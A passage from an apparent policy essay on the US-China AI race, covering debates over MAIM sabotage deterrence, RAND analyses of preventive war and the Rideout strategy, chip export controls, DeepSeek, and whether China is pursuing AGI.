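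In a collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggested that a faster and more transparent race might be safer because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other has. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thought speed was the danger because it encourages companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's proposal depends on transparency, but intense competition gives both sides reasons to hide their work.

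### Where is the red line?

*Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. For example, the rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line. The critique concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time for anyone to respond.

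Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. If those projections proved wrong, they said, inspections would let states set an earlier line. They also argued that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Courts also enforce laws with vague words such as "reasonable".

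The infrastructure example is weaker than it looks because a failed power grid is obvious to everyone, so the doubt is mainly about how Washington would respond. The same is true of Taiwan, MIRI's example. The United States leaves its response ambiguous, but nobody could miss a large-scale invasion. A laboratory, by contrast, could hand its research over to AI gradually, inside its own buildings, with people still approving some of the work. Rivals would then have to guess both whether it had crossed the line and what would follow.

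### Would the threat deter, or start a war?

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would stop anyone, because a government that gave up its project would lose roughly as much as if the project were sabotaged, while one that kept going might finish. They also thought the threat lacked credibility, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that data centres are vulnerable to attack. But neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are little evidence of whether anyone would dare to strike data centres in China or the United States.

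In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue. Small attacks would signal growing alarm, threats aimed at the riskiest methods would push developers towards safer ones, and a state that protected its project from sabotage would have less money left for research. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but it is more modest than the original claim that states would not dare to try. It also assumes that the rival would not retaliate against the small attacks.

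The threat can work only if China prefers the risk of war to American domination and the United States prefers giving up some AI development to a war with China, according to *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts about 70% confidence on a related premise, that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If the other premises were equally likely and independent, the probability that any three of them all hold would be only about a third.

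Wildeford and Delaney also doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage, since the two seemed only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that AI recursively improving itself could turn those months into an enormous gap. That is possible, but the case for MAIM then depends on an event nobody had yet observed.

The most serious criticism is that MAIM would cause the war it is supposed to prevent. Rehman and colleagues expected each side to study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argued that nuclear deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the arrangement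 would become dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja regarded the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and sabotage as self-defence. They said that MAIM was not meant to work by retaliation, and compared it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that China already has nuclear weapons and can hit American cities. Hendrycks and Khoja also conceded that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their models. They argued that MAIM would make such a war less likely, but it would do so only while sabotage remained easy.

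### How likely is a preventive war?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which pressure to act early might lead to war. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms, but found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

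Their framework has four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, how heavy the attacker's losses would be, and whether the state thinks conflict is coming anyway. A state that already has AGI may expect to win quickly and with few losses, which helps explain why a monopolist is the likelier attacker. The two-period example leads to the same conclusion. A monopolist that would win today with probability 0.95, but expects only even odds once its rival catches up, gets a payoff of 1.8 from war and at most 1.5 from peace. A laggard with a 0.4 chance of winning today gets only 0.7 from war, so it does better to take what it can in peace, even if its odds of winning later fall to zero.

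This finding fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's plan, in which a long American lead would make the world safer. It also complicates MAIM, which is mainly about laggards attacking leaders. However, laggards may still choose sabotage, which is less drastic than war, and the finding only compares likelihoods within an overall risk that Burdette and Demelash considered small.

Burdette and Demelash thought an attack was most likely if leaders expected AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expected rapid change and a lasting reward for reaching AGI first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 430* (2025) that government advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could make an attack more likely, though most people would consider it crazy not to tell them.

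Mueller pointed out in the RAND collection that Chinese leaders may not want to attack. They could let American companies do the expensive early work, copy or steal the results, and try to put them to use faster. Mazarr found that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the best models. As long as Chinese leaders see the competition this way, they don't expect the sharp fall in power that makes war attractive.

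### Surviving a rival's lead

RAND's researchers increasingly looked for ways to make attacks pointless. In an essay in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the options into protecting AI facilities, threatening to punish an attacker, and offering rivals reassurance or rewards. Protection doesn't depend on promises or threats, but a state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains undefended. Punishment may be cheaper, but it works badly if nobody can prove who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage.

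Mazarr combined protection with reassurance in a proposal he called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and strengthen the country against AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He expected superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would make a rival helpless. If he is wrong, his plan offers less protection, because a government is least likely to keep a promise not to attack when it thinks it is about to lose everything.

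Even rational states may remain tempted to sabotage each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) at RAND built a series of game-theoretic models of the race. Mutual sabotage was the dominant outcome, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes added to the instability. Cooperation became possible when Root included growing dangers shared by both sides, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

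In April 2026 RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a plan for living with a rival's lead in AI. Frelinger and Mueller drew on the developments that had steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when forces that could "ride out" a first strike and still retaliate gave leaders less reason to fire in a hurry. They wanted the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. They aimed to avoid disaster whoever was ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it.

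In the two-period example, Rideout is meant to raise the declining state's later odds. If they fall only to 0.2 instead of 0.05, peace is worth 1.2 and war 1.1, so the state has no reason to attack. But Rideout conflicts directly with MAIM over data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja wanted states to leave their AI projects open to sabotage, and would treat a heavily protected project as evidence of hostile intent if its owner refused to negotiate. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, wanted American AI to survive an attack. If the United States fortified its data centres, Chinese officials would have to decide whether it was preparing to withstand a Chinese lead or to secure its own.

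## What drove the change and who resisted it

In 2025 and 2026, Ding, Toner and Scharre still rejected the idea of a single race that one country wins for good, but they now had to argue about AGI, which they had barely discussed around 2018. Since then, AI had improved quickly, China had come to look like a stronger and more hostile rival, and people from AI companies had become much more prominent in the debate.

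### AGI starts to look close

Senior Biden administration officials grew more worried about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In January 2025, Axios reported that Biden's top officials had privately described every move as an effort to stop China from getting ahead in AI.

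Many AI researchers expected AI to take longer to surpass people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates of how long this will take have fallen quickly since.

Some people already held this belief before ChatGPT spread it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, alarmed some of the company's researchers, who left to found Anthropic. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, the administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Transformer attributes partly to fears about AGI.

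Faster progress also changed what the sceptics' institutions studied. Toner, by then running CSET, said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the gap between systems researchers could test and hypothetical AGI had narrowed in two years. CSET was hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI, though most of her staff were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon and will matter enormously. Toner thought AI might stay "jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which would make an automated researcher less likely to achieve ten years of progress in six months.

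CNAS, which had compared AI with electricity in 2018, published *Superpowers and AGI* in August 2026. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Its recommendations include an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. Yet the report does not accept Aschenbrenner's conclusion. It rejects the idea that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a competitive cost.

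### Ding's answer: diffusion

Ding argues that national power depends less on inventing a technology than on diffusion, or the spread of that technology into everyday use across an economy or a military. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) explains that his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, draws on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. The countries that gained a lasting advantage were the ones that spread new technologies widely.

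In May 2026 Ding used this argument against Anthropic, which had just published two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has a commanding lead, and in the other, China keeps pace and authoritarian governments lead in AI. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military AI capability in weeks. Ding replied in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that more than ten general-purpose technologies had taken far longer to spread. Electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through dramatic new weapons.

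Ding also doubted that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. China has strong cloud-computing companies, but its businesses use cloud services at half the American rate. He mocked Anthropic's timeline, too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and now the company was suggesting 2028. Ding said he had been hearing since 2017 that AGI was two years away.

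That joke does not fit what AI models could do by late 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the mostly software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks a model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

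METR tests models, though, not the armies or companies that might use them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much of running a war is open-ended, so a military might benefit more slowly than a software company.

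Ding conceded that AI could differ from earlier technologies if self-improving systems sped up both invention and diffusion. But he pointed to an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising AI agents. Ding thought a whole economy or military would find adapting much harder. He is probably right about today's agents, but better ones may leave less to clean up.

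Ding's theory is weakest on cyberattacks, which a small team could carry out without wider adoption of AI. Anthropic had warned that if a Chinese laboratory built a model like its Mythos, the Chinese Communist Party would be the first to have a system that could find and penetrate critical American infrastructure. Ding saw "some validity" in the claim, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might apply, but he was not convinced that AI would help attackers more than defenders. If it does, a state could gain from a short lead long before AI has spread through its economy.

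### Chip controls and DeepSeek

The export controls of October 2022, which the Biden administration tightened a year later, covered advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls made competition with China over AI official policy, but the reason officials gave for them kept changing. In a late-2025 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Toner recalled that officials first cited Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, neither of which usually needs huge clusters of data-centre chips. Officials then said they wanted to stop China building very advanced AI, which Toner thought made the most sense. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks defined winning the competition as selling more American chips.

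The sceptics had helped shape this policy. CSET researchers had identified chipmaking machines early on as a point where the United States and its allies could slow China, and Toner still supported controls on the machines. She thought the controls had done very little to antagonise Beijing, because Chinese leaders had assumed since at least 2015 that Washington would try to cut them off.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave American policy a larger role when he testified to a House committee in April 2026. Chan (2026) says in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the controls and earlier restrictions on Huawei shocked the Chinese government and led it to prioritise making its own chips. Domestic chips had nearly 41% of China's AI chip market by 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90% or more before 2023. The two accounts are compatible if Beijing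 already wanted self-sufficiency and the controls made it urgent. This looks like a security dilemma, because controls meant to protect the American lead also strengthened China's efforts to escape American pressure.

DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 made China look closer to the US in AI. Within days, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, 2026). Sacks said R1 proved that the race was competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But DeepSeek can only help explain why support for a race to AGI spread, because Aschenbrenner and the US-China Commission had both already called for one in 2024.

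### Is China racing to AGI?

Toner told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China were competing over AI, but not clearly racing. In a race, only the first to finish gains anything. AI might work that way if the first self-improving system kept extending its lead. If systems instead improve and spread gradually, there is no point at which one country wins. Toner thought it unclear which would happen, and considered it risky to treat the first as certain. She also doubted that the United States could stop China from stealing its best models. Theft would reduce the advantage of building them first, though China would still need enough chips to use them.

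Toner cited her CSET colleagues William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who argue that Beijing is pursuing both AGI and everyday applications. She agreed, but saw no evidence that Chinese leaders sought AGI the way leading American companies do. Official documents are hard to interpret because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or the more modest "general-purpose AI".

Chan was more definite, testifying that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to drug discovery. Transformer found no reference to AGI in AI Plus, the government's main plan for this. A state-led AGI project would require centralising the country's computing power, and Transformer reported no concerted effort to do so. However, in its five-year plan of March 2026, China promised to "explore development paths" for general AI.

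The best counter-evidence comes from Chinese companies. Toner called DeepSeek "very AGI-pilled", Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Transformer adds Zhipu AI. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* treats leading companies in both the US and China as racing towards AGI. But the American companies have much larger budgets. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

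Low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because Chinese companies lack both chips and capital, and those limits could ease. The mixed evidence best fits the view in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. Even analysts who dislike race language disagree about China. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), the former White House official R. David Edelman said racing was more "baked into the dynamic" in China, while Americans tended to use the idea to justify policies they had already chosen.

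### Who was speaking, and what they stood to gain

People in industry had talked of an AI race before, as CSET's study of three news outlets had shown. By 2024 and 2025, however, people who had worked at or invested in AI companies were writing the most prominent texts about AGI and war. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Wang's company sold AI services to the Pentagon. Toner, one of the industry's critics, also had ties to it, having sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

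Transformer's article is the fullest account of how companies used the race. It mixes public records with conclusions about motive and influence.

| What Transformer documents | What it infers |
|---|---|
| Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war"; his company had secured a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 | Some advocates of the race want government contracts |
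| OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and in every policy proposal | OpenAI uses China as an all-purpose argument for its wish list |
| The foundation Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, and WIRED traced the chip controls to officials with ties to CSET | These groups, with Schmidt and others, shaped the Biden administration's thinking |
| Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and several of his AI appointees came from technology investment firms | A different group of companies and investors shaped Trump's priorities |

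The left-hand column shows what companies said, whom they paid and where officials had worked, but not what those officials would otherwise have believed. Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government funding, though that is an opinion about Altman's motives. Altman's claim is a notable precedent for Helberg's in 2024.

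Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, and discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The article draws on a paper that its author and Transformer's editor helped write, so it is not an independent check on that research.

Commercial interest cannot explain everything, because companies favored opposite policies in response to the same rivalry. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Both positions suit their companies, since Chinese laboratories compete with Anthropic and could buy AMD's chips. But some supporters of an American lead had no AI product to sell, such as the historian Hal Brands, who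 calls American advantage "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era" in a 2026 book that Alnajar reviewed.

Nobody has measured well how far expert opinion as a whole moved, and there are few counts of race language after 2020, the year CSET's count of news articles ends. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies a theme of "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's values and interests, but two years of hearings cannot show whether that theme was growing. The analyst Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that a winner-takes-all view had "seized Washington", including most think tanks, but this was his impression, not a count. Dissent was also easy to find. For example, *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), by the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson, argued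 that the contest was not a race and was not worth pursuing.

### Scharre's "adoption competition"

Scharre told TIME that his worry about AI accidents was a minority view in the national-security community, which tends to put staying ahead of competitors first. He accepts that there is a rivalry but calls it an "adoption competition". In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded for 80,000 Hours in October 2025, he said it was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. Defense One nonetheless used the term that December in the headline *Paul Scharre explains the global AI arms race* (2025).

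He now put AI at about 1% of the American defence budget, compared with 0.7% in 2021. This is hardly an update, since he took the figure from work Bloomberg had done "a couple years ago", and he said the Defense Department had no good number of its own. According to Transformer, the department's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. Despite this fast growth, the sums are far too small to meet Wallace's definition of an arms race. The request is also much smaller than Bloomberg's $5 billion estimate for 2020, so the result depends heavily on what one counts as AI.

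Scharre thought the delay in adopting AI mattered more than who had the best model. He assumed that American laboratories might lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months, but that the American military was at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in using AI. If the American delay is five years and the Chinese delay is four, a one-year American lead in models leaves the two militaries using equally advanced AI. This holds however fast models improve, unless the leader's AI also helps its military adopt new systems sooner. Scharre expected the fastest adoption in cyberwarfare, where logistics do not slow new systems down as they do on a battlefield.
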